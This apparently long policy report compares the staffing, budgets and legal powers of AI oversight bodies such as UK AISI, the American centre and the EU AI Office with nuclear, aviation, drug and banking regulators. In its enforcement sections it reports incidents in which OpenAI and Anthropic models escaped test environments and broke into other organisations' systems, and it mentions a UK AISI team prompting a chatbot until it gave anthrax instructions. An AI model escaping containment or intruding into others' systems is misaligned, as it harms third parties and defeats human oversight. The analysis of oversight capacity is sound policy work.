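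A company's power to end access is a weak reason to leave an evaluator out of the public total, since UK AISI also depends on companies' goodwill and would still be counted. UK AISI differs from METR in that it works for the government. Ministers can ask it to look at a particular danger, and it can give them everything it finds, subject to its agreements with the company. No official can direct METR's team at Anthropic, and the evidence that Anthropic redacted does not go to a regulator. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is part of OpenAI's own governance.

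Embedded evaluators currently add nothing to public capacity under the test used for laboratories. They still deserve their own row, because leaving them out would hide some of the best-informed scrutiny that AI companies receive. Six METR staff working all year at Anthropic and six Apollo staff working for four months at OpenAI come to 8 FTE, excluding teams whose size is unknown. Adding these 8 to the 33 people that CAISSI's budget might pay for would inflate the American figure by about a quarter.

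A government could turn this work into public capacity without employing the evaluators, but it would have to commission the assessments, receive the full results and prevent the company from ending access on its own. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious problems to a government body if the company's board fails to resolve them. They also cite Illinois' SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The state decides what the auditor must check, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

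## Choosing what to divide by

UK AISI probably has about twice as many staff per dollar of AI sales in Britain as the FAA's certification service has per dollar of American aircraft sales. If worldwide AI sales are used instead, UK AISI has about a tenth as many staff per dollar as the FAA service. The staff counts are the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from the choice of AI sales figure.

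Six denominators are in common use or would be reasonable, and they help to answer different questions.

| Denominator | Question | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Industry revenue | Could the industry pay for more oversight? | Company accounts, trade statistics |
| Investment | How much more will there be to oversee in a few years? | Surveys of private funding, companies' capital spending |
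| Number of firms | How much attention can each company get? | Regulators' registers |
| Units overseen | How much labour goes into each reactor, application or model? | Counts of licences, applications and releases |
| Total government spending | How high a priority is this for the government? | National budgets |
| Expected harm | How much does oversight cost relative to the danger? | Risk studies; for AI, mostly judgement |

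### Seven bodies compared

The next table applies four of these denominators. The first three ratios use staff and the last uses money.

| Body | Staff | Staff per $1 billion of sales in its own market | Staff per firm | Staff per unit | Budget per million of government spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | 33 (estimate) | 0.7 | 7 | 1.3 per model | $2 |
| UK AISI | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 per model | £47 |
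| EU AI Office, enforcement | 71 | 3.6 | 14 | 2.8 per model | €56 (estimate) |
| NRC, operating reactors | 1,747 | 44 | 87 | 18 per reactor | $87 |
| FAA, aircraft certification | 1,500 | 10 | 24 | Unknown | $54 |
| FDA, new prescription drugs | 5,153 | 11 | Unknown | 33 per application | $250 |
| OCC | 2,767 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 per bank | $170 |

The American rows are for fiscal 2026, except for the drug figures, which are for 2025, and the FAA headcount, which is older. The British row is for 2025–26. The *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, which then housed UK AISI, confirms that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. The comparators' counts include support staff, so their ratios are somewhat too high compared with the British one. The 71 European staff, counted as of mid-2026, work in the AI Office's compliance and safety units, according to Politis' *EU Begins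 Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The revenue figures are rough. American reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours a year, which at $50 each would bring in about $39 billion. The other American figures are round estimates: $150 billion for civil aircraft, engines and parts, $450 billion for brand-name drugs and $700 billion for the OCC's banks. Sales of frontier AI are assumed to be $100 billion worldwide, with half in the United States, a fifth in the EU and a twentieth in Britain. The numbers of frontier developers (five) and new models a year (25) are also assumptions. The FAA's ratio per firm is too high because it includes only the 63 organisations with delegated authority.

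Several rankings change from column to column. The OCC has the fewest staff per firm of the six bodies with a figure, but the second-largest budget relative to government spending. UK AISI ranks second on local sales, behind the NRC and ahead of the drug and aviation regulators, but second from last on government spending. CAISSI is last in every column except staff per firm, where it is ahead of the OCC, so the finding that it is small depends little on the denominator.

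The European ratio depends heavily on whose spending is counted. The office's budget is unknown, so the estimate multiplies 71 people by an assumed €150,000 each, which gives about €10.7 million. Dividing that by the EU's own budget of roughly €190 billion a year gives €56 per million, more than in Britain. But most government spending in Europe is national. Dividing by the roughly €9 trillion that all European governments spend gives €1.2 per million, about half the American ratio.

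### Revenue

An industry's revenue is a reasonable guide to whether it could afford fees like those that reactor owners and drug companies pay, but a poor guide to its regulator's workload. A developer's models don't become harder to test when it doubles its prices, and a free model can be as dangerous as an expensive one.

Domestic and worldwide sales are both defensible divisors for AI. The EU AI Act applies to models on the European market, so European sales are a fair measure of the EU's stake. But UK AISI has to do the same work on a model whether a twentieth or half of its users are British. Dividing by $100 billion of worldwide sales gives UK AISI 1 employee per billion dollars, the European enforcement units 0.7 and CAISI 0.3, all well below the OCC's 4.0.

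Some frontier developers belong to much larger companies, and including revenue from outside AI can distort the comparison. Lawfare calculated that the maximum EU fine for Alphabet, at 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would exceed €9 billion. That implies a turnover of more than €300 billion, or about $350 billion, most of it from advertising. Adding it to the assumed $100 billion of AI sales would cut every AI body's ratio by more than three-quarters. Company-wide revenue helps show how large a fine a company could pay, but AI revenue is the better denominator for oversight of AI.

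AI companies also tend to quote "annualised" revenue, which is usually one month's sales multiplied by 12. If a company's sales double steadily over a year, the annualised figure at the end is about 1.4 times what the company earned during the year. Banks and drug companies report the revenue they earned during the year in their accounts, which is the smaller of these two figures.

### Investment

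In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared the budgets of AI safety institutes with private investment in AI. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) noted that the United States had authorised at most $10 million for its institute for fiscal 2024 and 2025, less than Britain, Canada, the EU and Singapore had announced. The group argued that the budget figures alone understated how far the United States was behind, because the country invests far more in AI than any of the others.

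Adjusting for private AI investment raises the ratio of UK AISI's budget to CAISI's from about 6 to about 100. The group took its investment figures from the Stanford AI Index, which put private AI investment in 2023 at about $67 billion in the United States and $3.8 billion in Britain.

That hundredfold gap is a fair reason to criticize a government that promotes its AI industry and spends little on checking it. It is a much weaker measure of whether either institute can do its job, because money raised in California pays for models that people use in London, and UK AISI tests those models too. Britain's ratio is high partly because it has few large AI investors, which doesn't reflect the quality of its oversight.

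For the 2024 comparison, Center for AI Policy also had to guess how long the EU's "initial budget" would last, and assumed five years. That budget is usually given as €46.5 million, which would be €9.3 million a year. The EU AI Office later had more than 125 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which would leave about €74,000 for each of them. Commission officials generally cost more than that, so the money either covered a shorter period or did not pay for everyone. If it covered two years, the EU's ratio in the comparison would have been two and a half times as high.

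Dividing by data-centre spending gives a more extreme result. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of roughly $650 billion for the year, by commonly quoted figures. Much of this was for AI data centres, but some was for ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. UK AISI has 0.15 staff per billion dollars of this planned spending. American reactor owners invest very roughly $5 billion a year, so the NRC has about 350 staff per billion. The gap between the two bodies is more than 2,000-fold by this measure, but only about fourfold by staff per firm.

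Most of that difference exists because American nuclear companies are running old plants while AI companies are building new ones. Investment is useful for predicting how much oversight AI will need, but a good comparison would use an industry at the same stage, such as nuclear power in the 1970s. Analysts can also easily count the same dollar several times. An investor gives money to a developer, which pays a cloud company, which builds a data centre. The money can appear as private investment, cloud revenue and capital spending.

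### Firms and models

The number of staff per firm depends on which firms are counted. The table gives the EU AI Office 14 enforcement staff for each of five frontier developers. But the EU's rules also cover many smaller providers of general-purpose models, and the office sent requests for information to more than 30 of them in August 2026, according to the news website Forkast. Dividing by 30 providers gives 2.4 staff per firm, slightly below the OCC's ratio. The lower ratio is right for the office's whole caseload, while the higher one is right for its work on the most capable models if staff spend nearly all their time on those models.

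Numerators can have the same fault. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff in total. Dividing that total by five developers would give 28 per firm, twice the ratio for enforcement staff.

Units are closer to the actual work, but they are a good denominator only if the regulator does not control how many there are. By March 2026, UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. The institute was then about two and a half years old, so it had tested roughly 12 models a year and had about eight technical staff for each of them. Had it tested half as many, it would have had 16 staff per model and appeared better staffed. The number of models that developers release is therefore a better denominator than the number an agency tests. With 25 releases a year, the ratio is four technical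 staff per model, as in the table.

### The $850 million calculation

The think tank IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISSI would need $84 million a year. It adds that if the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on its centre as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. IFP does not show how it got this number, but the general method is clear:

American equivalent = (British institute's budget ÷ British government spending) × American government spending

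UK AISI's £66 million is about 0.0047 percent of the roughly £1.4 trillion that the British public sector spends in a year. Applying that percentage to the about $7 trillion in American federal spending requires no exchange rate and gives $330 million, well under half of IFP's figure.

| UK AISI budget | British spending | American spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66 million | £1.4 trillion, all public spending | $7 trillion, federal | $330 million |
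| £66 million | £1.4 trillion, all public spending | $11 trillion, all levels of government | $520 million |
| £66 million | £520 billion, departments' day-to-day budgets | $7 trillion, federal | $890 million |
| £100 million | £1.4 trillion, all public spending | $7 trillion, federal | $500 million |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because British public spending includes councils and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, while US federal spending leaves out the states. The third row comes close to $850 million, but it excludes pensions, benefits and debt interest from the British total and includes them in the American one. Whether or not IFP made this mismatch, $850 million is hard to defend as a like-for-like figure.

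The last row allows for changes in the British institute's budget. The £66 million was for 2025–26 only. In October 2025, the department planned to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30 to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). If the extra £120 million that the government announced in October 2026 is spread evenly over three years, the yearly budget will be £100 million.

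IFP's broader point still holds after the correction. Even $330 million is 22 times CAISSI's 2026 budget and about four times what IFP thinks an equipped centre would need. But a share of government spending measures how much priority a government gives the work, not how much the work needs. The United States does not need five times as many people as Britain to test the same model. A government that spends a twentieth as much as Britain would match the British share by giving its institute £3.3 million. At the cost per employee that IFP assumes for CAISSI, that would pay for about ten people, who would have to test the same models as the larger institutes.

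Dividing by federal spending works even less well for the other regulators, because the companies they oversee pay for much of their work. Fees cover 84 percent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. These regulators' large budgets relative to federal spending therefore do not show that taxpayers give them a high priority.

### Expected harm

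Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over outcomes. In principle it is the best denominator for comparing dangerous industries, because it measures what oversight is meant to reduce.

The NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents, known as NUREG-1150, estimated that a reactor at the Surry plant in Virginia had about a 4 in 100,000 chance per year of core damage from failures inside the plant. Assume that this holds for every American reactor and that one in four such accidents releases a large amount of radioactivity. The probability of a large release is then 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The French institute IRSN estimated that a major accident would cost about €430 billion, or roughly $500 billion, so for 95 reactors:

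expected harm = 95 × 0.00001 × $500 billion = $475 million a year

The NRC spends about $608 million a year on operating reactors, including support. That is $1.28 of oversight for each dollar of expected harm.

Suppose the only AI catastrophe is one that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, close to the values American agencies use to assess safety rules, the loss is $10 trillion. The table shows the oversight budget that would match the NRC's ratio.

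| Yearly probability of the catastrophe | Expected harm per year | Matching AI oversight budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $13 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $130 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $130 billion |

The budget rises in exact proportion to the probability, and nobody has a good estimate of the probability. Nuclear engineers can at least study pumps and valves that have failed, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and informed people disagree by more than the range of the table. A risk of one in a million would make CAISSI's $15 million about right, and a risk of one in a thousand would call for almost 900 times as much.

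The size of the loss matters just as much. If the catastrophe were human extinction, eight billion lives at the same value and a probability of 1 in 10,000 would give a budget of about $10 trillion a year, more than all federal spending. No regulator could use that much money, so equal spending per unit of harm stops being a sensible rule at some point.

The nuclear half of the calculation is uncertain too. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had two accidents with very large releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, ten times the figure above. Using it would cut every budget in the table by a factor of ten. American plants may well be safer than the world average, but the budgets depend heavily on this one input.

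Another problem is that these estimates describe plants the NRC already regulates. Good oversight lowers the expected harm, which raises spending per dollar of harm and makes a successful regulator look wasteful. It would be better to divide by the harm expected without the regulator, but estimating that requires guessing how carelessly companies would behave.

It is more honest to work backwards from the present budget to the probability that would justify it. On the first set of assumptions, CAISSI's budget matches the NRC's ratio if the yearly chance of the million-death catastrophe is about 1 in 850,000, and UK AISI's matches at about 1 in 140,000. Readers can compare these figures with their own estimates of the risk. Because such a catastrophe would cross borders, the strictest version of the calculation would use the combined budgets of every country's AI bodies.

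### Fixed costs and scale

Ratios per firm or per model also depend on how many there are. Some of an agency's work is the same however many companies it oversees, such as building tests, keeping secure computers and employing a specialist in biological weapons. The rest grows with each company. A simple model is:

staff = fixed staff + (staff per developer × number of developers)

Suppose an agency needs 20 people for fixed work and four more for each developer it oversees. An agency overseeing one developer needs 24 people. An agency overseeing ten needs 60, far fewer than the 240 that ten separate agencies would need. An agency overseeing 95 needs 400, or about 4.2 per developer. The agency with one developer has almost six times as many staff per developer as the agency with 95, even though both are equally thorough.

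Dividing staff by the number of firms makes AI bodies look better staffed than they are, because there are few frontier developers and many reactors and banks.

AI testing probably has large fixed costs. The Star reported that a team at UK AISI used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. Once a team has such an algorithm, trying it on another model is relatively cheap. IFP expects that tests, once built, could run for many years before needing major updates. In its plan for an equipped centre, developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million a year, while monitoring AI and running the tests costs $13.7 million. If the first sum is fixed and the second covers 25 models, covering 50 would raise the combined cost by only 36 percent, from $38.3 million to $52 million.

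The actual saving may be smaller. IFP notes that evaluators must experiment to find the set-up in which each model performs best, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check whether a result is genuine. Whenever tests lose their value, evaluators must also redo some of the "fixed" work.

Some work could even grow faster than the number of developers. If a regulator had to study how AI agents from different companies behave together, ten developers would give it 45 pairs to examine. At one person per pair, the agency in the example would need 105 people instead of 60. Release dates also affect staffing. An agency that oversees many developers can usually keep its staff busy and needs fewer reserve staff per developer, because a quiet month at one company offsets a busy month at another. That advantage disappears if developers rush out models in response to their rivals.

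One-off costs should be treated separately from running costs. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger American centre that would cost $67–155 million a year to run and $155–275 million to set up. Counting all the set-up costs in the first year would give a budget of $222–430 million, which cannot fairly be compared with the running costs of an agency that bought its buildings decades ago. Spreading them over five years gives $98–210 million a year.

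### How to choose and report a denominator

Analysts should choose a denominator that fits their question before they look at the results. The number of models that developers release is the best denominator for judging whether a testing body has enough people, with a separate allowance for fixed costs. Analysts should use AI revenue to ask whether companies could pay for more oversight, and a government's spending to ask how much that government cares. Investment is best used only for forecasts, and expected harm only for showing what a budget implies about risk.

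The numerator and denominator have to cover the same year, territory and work. A ratio should not divide all 140 staff of the EU AI Office by the number of frontier developers alone, or a British budget for 2025–26 by the AI industry's sales for 2027.

A writer should also give at least one ratio that is less favourable to the conclusion, and say so if the ranking changes. A fair summary of UK AISI's staffing would include two comparisons. AISI had about four technical staff per frontier model released in a year, while the FDA's programme had 33 people per new drug application. But AISI had 20 technical staff per frontier developer, while the OCC had fewer than three employees per bank.

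## Legal powers and headcount

FDA reviewers can keep a drug off the market until the evidence satisfies them, but UK AISI's testers cannot delay a model's release, however many of them work on it. Suppose two bodies have the same number of staff per model, with 100 equally skilled evaluators each, and both find that a new model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen. The first can order the developer to withdraw the model and fine it if it refuses, while the second can only ask the developer to fix the problem.

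Six powers account for most of this difference.

| Body | Demand information | Enter and inspect | Require tests | Block or withdraw a product | Fine | Set binding rules | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | No | No | No | No | No | No | None of its own |
| UK AISI | No | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Partly | Yes | After release; before it only in urgent cases | Yes | Partly | EU AI Act, Articles 55, 91–93 and 101 |
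| NRC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before and after | Yes | Yes | Atomic Energy Act, sections 103, 161, 186 and 234 |
| FAA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before and after | Yes | Yes | 49 U.S. Code 44701–44713, 46104 and 46301 |
| FDA (drugs) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before and after | Partly | Yes | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, sections 303, 505, 701 and 704 |
| OCC | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the largest banks | After | Yes | Yes | 12 U.S. Code 93a, 481, 1818 and 5365 |

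The EU AI Office can access a developer's computer systems, but unlike the European Commission's competition investigators, it has no right under the AI Act to search offices. The Commission can adjust some technical thresholds in the Act, but the EU's legislators set the main duties. The FDA can itself fine drug companies for only a few kinds of breach and otherwise has to go to court. The OCC charters national banks before they open and can order them to stop unsafe practices, but it does not approve most bank products in advance.

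The European powers formally belong to the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) made the office part of an existing department and tasked it with investigating possible breaches and helping to prepare the Commission's decisions. It said the officials would come from staff already in that department, so the office received a large legal mandate without a guarantee of new staff.

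### The European powers, step by step

Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to use four articles of the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The articles roughly form a sequence, though the office can skip steps.

1. **Information (Article 91).** The office requests documents, such as technical records and test results. If a developer ignores a first request, the Commission can send another that carries the threat of a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
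2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the information is insufficient, or if the office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.
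4. **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model as for breaching the main rules. A developer therefore can't reduce its maximum fine by withholding evidence. Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for those two failures, which contradicts the article.

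The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators can ask for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its source code and the computers that host it. They can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to switch off any logging that would show what they did. On paper, this is more than any private evaluator inside an AI company has obtained by agreement.

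The same regulation could make those evaluators harder to hire. The Commission must consider whether an expert had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but several of the groups with the most experience of frontier models signed agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026.

Fining a developer also takes a lot of work. The Commission opens proceedings, sends its preliminary findings and gives the developer at least 21 days to answer. It must let the developer's outside lawyers and experts see the file, and may have to decide document by document whether a business secret should stay hidden. If it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can temporarily keep a model off the market before taking any of these steps.

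### What the Commission has used so far

By early December the Commission had used only the first of these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in August that the first requests covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Only some of the leading developers received these questions, because the office was already in close contact with others. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

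The office then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies gave it documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews report. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms the requests. In them, the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

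The Commission's spokesman threatened further action in September, saying it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said on 6 December that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

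Any such case will depend on whether the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the models escaped, as some lawyers argue it does. The Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. If the lawyers are right, hiring another hundred investigators would not help the office act on these incidents.

### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

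UK AISI and the American centre depend on agreements that companies can decline to sign. Nobody in the federal government or at a developer has to act on the American centre's findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

In 2026 the US Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, as the American centre was then called, seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer reports that its work had little influence on the decision, which came from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. The country's best testers thus worked in a different office from the officials who had the power to block models. More evaluators at CAISI would not have helped much unless those officials had used their findings.

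An oversight body can find vulnerabilities without any legal powers, as UK AISI has done. According to Transformer, Anthropic and OpenAI's published documents on these models and on GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, its American counterpart. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, and closer ties to its government's cybersecurity agency and the prime minister's office. The documents may understate CAISI's work, since the US government could have kept some findings secret. But neither body has legal powers, so the difference suggests that staff and connections matter even without them.

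### State laws and federal bills

California and New York have gone further than the federal government, mostly by requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law lets officials test a model or stop its release.

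Several bills in Congress would change the American centre's position, but the ones closest to passing would add little power.

| Bill or draft | What it would do | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Puts the centre into law and authorises $20 million a year | None |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Puts the centre into law and creates prize competitions | None; its standards and testing are voluntary |
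| Great American AI Act (draft) | Authorises $100 million, moves the centre out of NIST and has it license private auditors | Developers must hire an auditor but need not follow its advice |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Senate) | Creates an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day |

The first bill cleared committee in June. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" but withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reported. Under the House Science Committee (2026) text, the commerce secretary "may" study whether the centre needs more authority but is not required to. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and the stability could help it recruit.

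MeriTalk describes the second bill as a revival of one that passed a Senate committee in 2024. The last bill, which Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September, is the only one with large fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The fine for one violation that lasted a year would be up to $91 million. The European maximum for a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales would be $600 million. The introduced bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

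### If a company refuses

The bodies differ most when a company refuses to cooperate. If a developer will not share an unreleased model, UK AISI can tell ministers and say publicly that it has not tested the model, but the release can go ahead. The American centre can warn officials, but it can no longer go public because the administration stopped it from publishing. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them, so testers do not need permission. The centre found serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (senator's letter in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

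The EU AI Office can set a deadline for access to a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that misses it. State officials in California can sue a developer that fails to report an incident, but they cannot demand access to its model.

The older regulators rarely have to go that far. If a drug company withholds trial data, the FDA can refuse to approve the drug. The FAA can refuse a certificate, and the NRC can suspend a plant's licence. The OCC can issue subpoenas and ban individual executives from banking. These companies answer questions quickly because delay usually hurts them more than it hurts the regulator.

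### Who has to prove what

American law requires a drug maker to show that its product is safe and to provide "substantial evidence" that it works. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. An AI developer can release a model without anyone's approval, so an authority that wants to stop the release has to find a fault first.

The EU AI Act is somewhere in between. Article 55 makes developers of the most capable models test them and reduce serious risks, so the office can build on the developers' own work. But the Commission must prove a breach before it can fine anyone. Article 93 lets it order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so it needs people who can evaluate the model.

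Legal powers could increase or reduce the number of staff an oversight body needs. The table starts from the FDA's 7,849 hours for a novel drug, with each person working 1,500 hours a year. Its other assumptions are that 25 frontier models come out each year and that finding a fault takes three times as long as checking a developer's evidence.

| Who has the burden | Models examined | Hours per model | Staff needed |
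|---|---|---|---|
| Developer proves safety | 25 | 7,849 | 131 |
| Authority looks for faults in every model | 25 | 23,547 | 392 |
| Authority looks for faults in a fifth of models | 5 | 23,547 | 78 |

An authority that has to find faults itself needs more people per model, but it can choose which models to examine. It can therefore manage with fewer staff than an approval regulator if it accepts that 20 models will be released unchecked. Tips can help it choose, and the EU AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

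The burden of proof also determines who suffers when the regulator is short of staff. A shortage at the FDA delays drug approvals, which is why drug companies agreed in 1992 to pay for more reviewers. An AI authority that is short of staff examines fewer models, and the public bears the extra risk, so developers have much less reason to lobby for a larger regulator, and some may prefer a small one.

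### Substitutes or complements?

If powers and staff are substitutes, a body can make up for a lack of one with more of the other. If they are complements, each is worth little without the other. The simplest versions are:

substitutes: effect = (staff + powers) ÷ 2

complements: effect = staff × powers

Here both inputs run from 0 to 1, where 1 means everything the body needs. The three bodies in the table are invented.

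| Body | Staff | Powers | Effect if substitutes | Effect if complements | Gain from 0.2 more staff, if complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed adviser | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Thinly staffed enforcer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Balanced regulator | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If powers and staff are substitutes, the three regulators are equally effective. If they are complements, the balanced regulator is three times as effective as the adviser, and the enforcer gains nine times as much as the adviser from the same new staff. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to hire staff or change the law.

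The supervision of American thrifts in the 1980s supports the second model, because legal authority was of little use once hardly any supervisors were left to exercise it.

EU data protection law is a less extreme case. Since 2018 national authorities have been able to fine companies up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover, a higher limit than the AI Act's. According to Lawfare, critics have accused some of the 27 national authorities of having too few resources and applying the law inconsistently. Ireland's authority, which had roughly 200 staff in 2022, is the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It opened an inquiry into Meta's transfers of data to the United States in 2020 and fined the company €1.2 billion in 2023.

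That fine shows that a thinly staffed enforcer can still act, though slowly. More staff would not have solved everything, because the Irish authority had not wanted to fine Meta at all, and the other European authorities overruled it. Willingness to use a power also matters, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors had both the authority to act and a long list of findings. The EU AI Office avoids the problem of 27 different enforcers because the Commission handles these cases itself, but a staff shortage in that one office affects the whole EU.

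UK AISI is the best evidence against the complements model in its simple form. Its legal powers are zero, so its effect should be zero too, yet developers have fixed vulnerabilities it found. What its staff need is access to models, and so far companies have mostly given it willingly. The complements model works better if access replaces legal powers in the formula:

access = c + (1 − c) × L × q

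Here c is the share of requests that companies grant willingly, L is the chance that an oversight body can obtain the rest by law, and q is how useful compelled information is compared with volunteered information. If companies grant 80 percent of UK AISI's requests, its access is 0.8 even though L is zero. But a company is most likely to refuse when it has something to hide, so the 20 percent refused may matter more than its size suggests.

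### Do companies speak more frankly to a body without powers?

Defenders of voluntary testing argue that compulsion would make companies less open. Engineers may describe a problem they only half understand to a research institute that wants to help fix it. If the institute could fine their employer, lawyers would check every answer, and the company might stop writing down its doubts. UK AISI could then learn less, even though it had more rights.

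The formula shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose a new law forced companies to hand over 90 percent of the information they had refused to give, and compelled information was 60 percent as useful.

| | Granted willingly | Access |
|---|---|---|
| No legal powers | 80% | 0.80 |
| Powers, with cooperation unchanged | 80% | 0.91 |
| Powers, with less cooperation | 50% | 0.77 |

On these assumptions, UK AISI would be worse off only if companies willingly granted fewer than about 57 percent of its requests. That would be a large drop, but it could happen if companies came to see the institute as a prosecutor.

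The evidence from other industries is mildly reassuring. Bank examiners have extensive powers, yet banks talk to them fairly openly, partly because the findings stay confidential. In American aviation, the FAA enforces the rules, but pilots and mechanics can send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report this way within ten days.

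The first European case also suggests this. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their models' escapes to an office that could already compel them to do so, so its powers did not end cooperation. But the documents were not enough, and the office needed its powers to request the rest. The companies might have disclosed more to a body that could not punish them, but such a body could have done nothing if they had not.

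Britain could adopt the aviation arrangement if Parliament passes the inspection clause that the government tabled in October. UK AISI would keep testing models by agreement with companies, and a separate team would use the legal powers when a company refused. That team could be small because it would handle only refusals, but it would need lawyers and investigators as well as people who can test models.

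## Whether mature regulators are a fair comparison for AI

UK AISI turned three in November 2026. The NRC opened in 1975 with about 1,970 people from an older agency, and the OCC dates from the American Civil War. These regulators may therefore be larger than the AI bodies partly because they are older. AI may also differ so much from reactors, aircraft, medicines and banks that their regulators would be a poor comparison even at the same age.

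### Why the comparison makes sense

A reactor owner and an AI developer both profit from an activity that could hurt people who never dealt with them. If the harm exceeds what the company can pay, the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. Private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped owners' liability for them.

The companies also know more about their products than officials do, as Boeing did about the MCAS software on the 737 MAX. AI developers see how a model behaves throughout its training, while an outside tester may see only the finished version.

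Very rare disasters are also hard to learn from. A company can go decades without one and conclude that its precautions are good, when it may only have been lucky.

These similarities are a good reason to have a public body with expert staff, but they don't show how many people it needs. Dams and chemical plants have the same features, and their regulators vary greatly in size.

### Where AI differs

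Critics of the comparison point to several differences, which affect staffing in different ways. Only one clearly calls for more people in a central AI body.

| How AI differs | Effect on staffing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One model has many uses | Different staff, in more agencies | A bank supervisor can judge a lending system better than a model tester can |
| Models change within months | More staff | Evaluators must test again, though they can reuse many tests |
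| Anyone with the files can copy a model | Fewer inspectors, more security specialists | One test covers every identical copy, but nobody can recall a stolen model |
| Safety standards are unsettled | Different staff | Researchers have to invent tests before inspectors can apply them |
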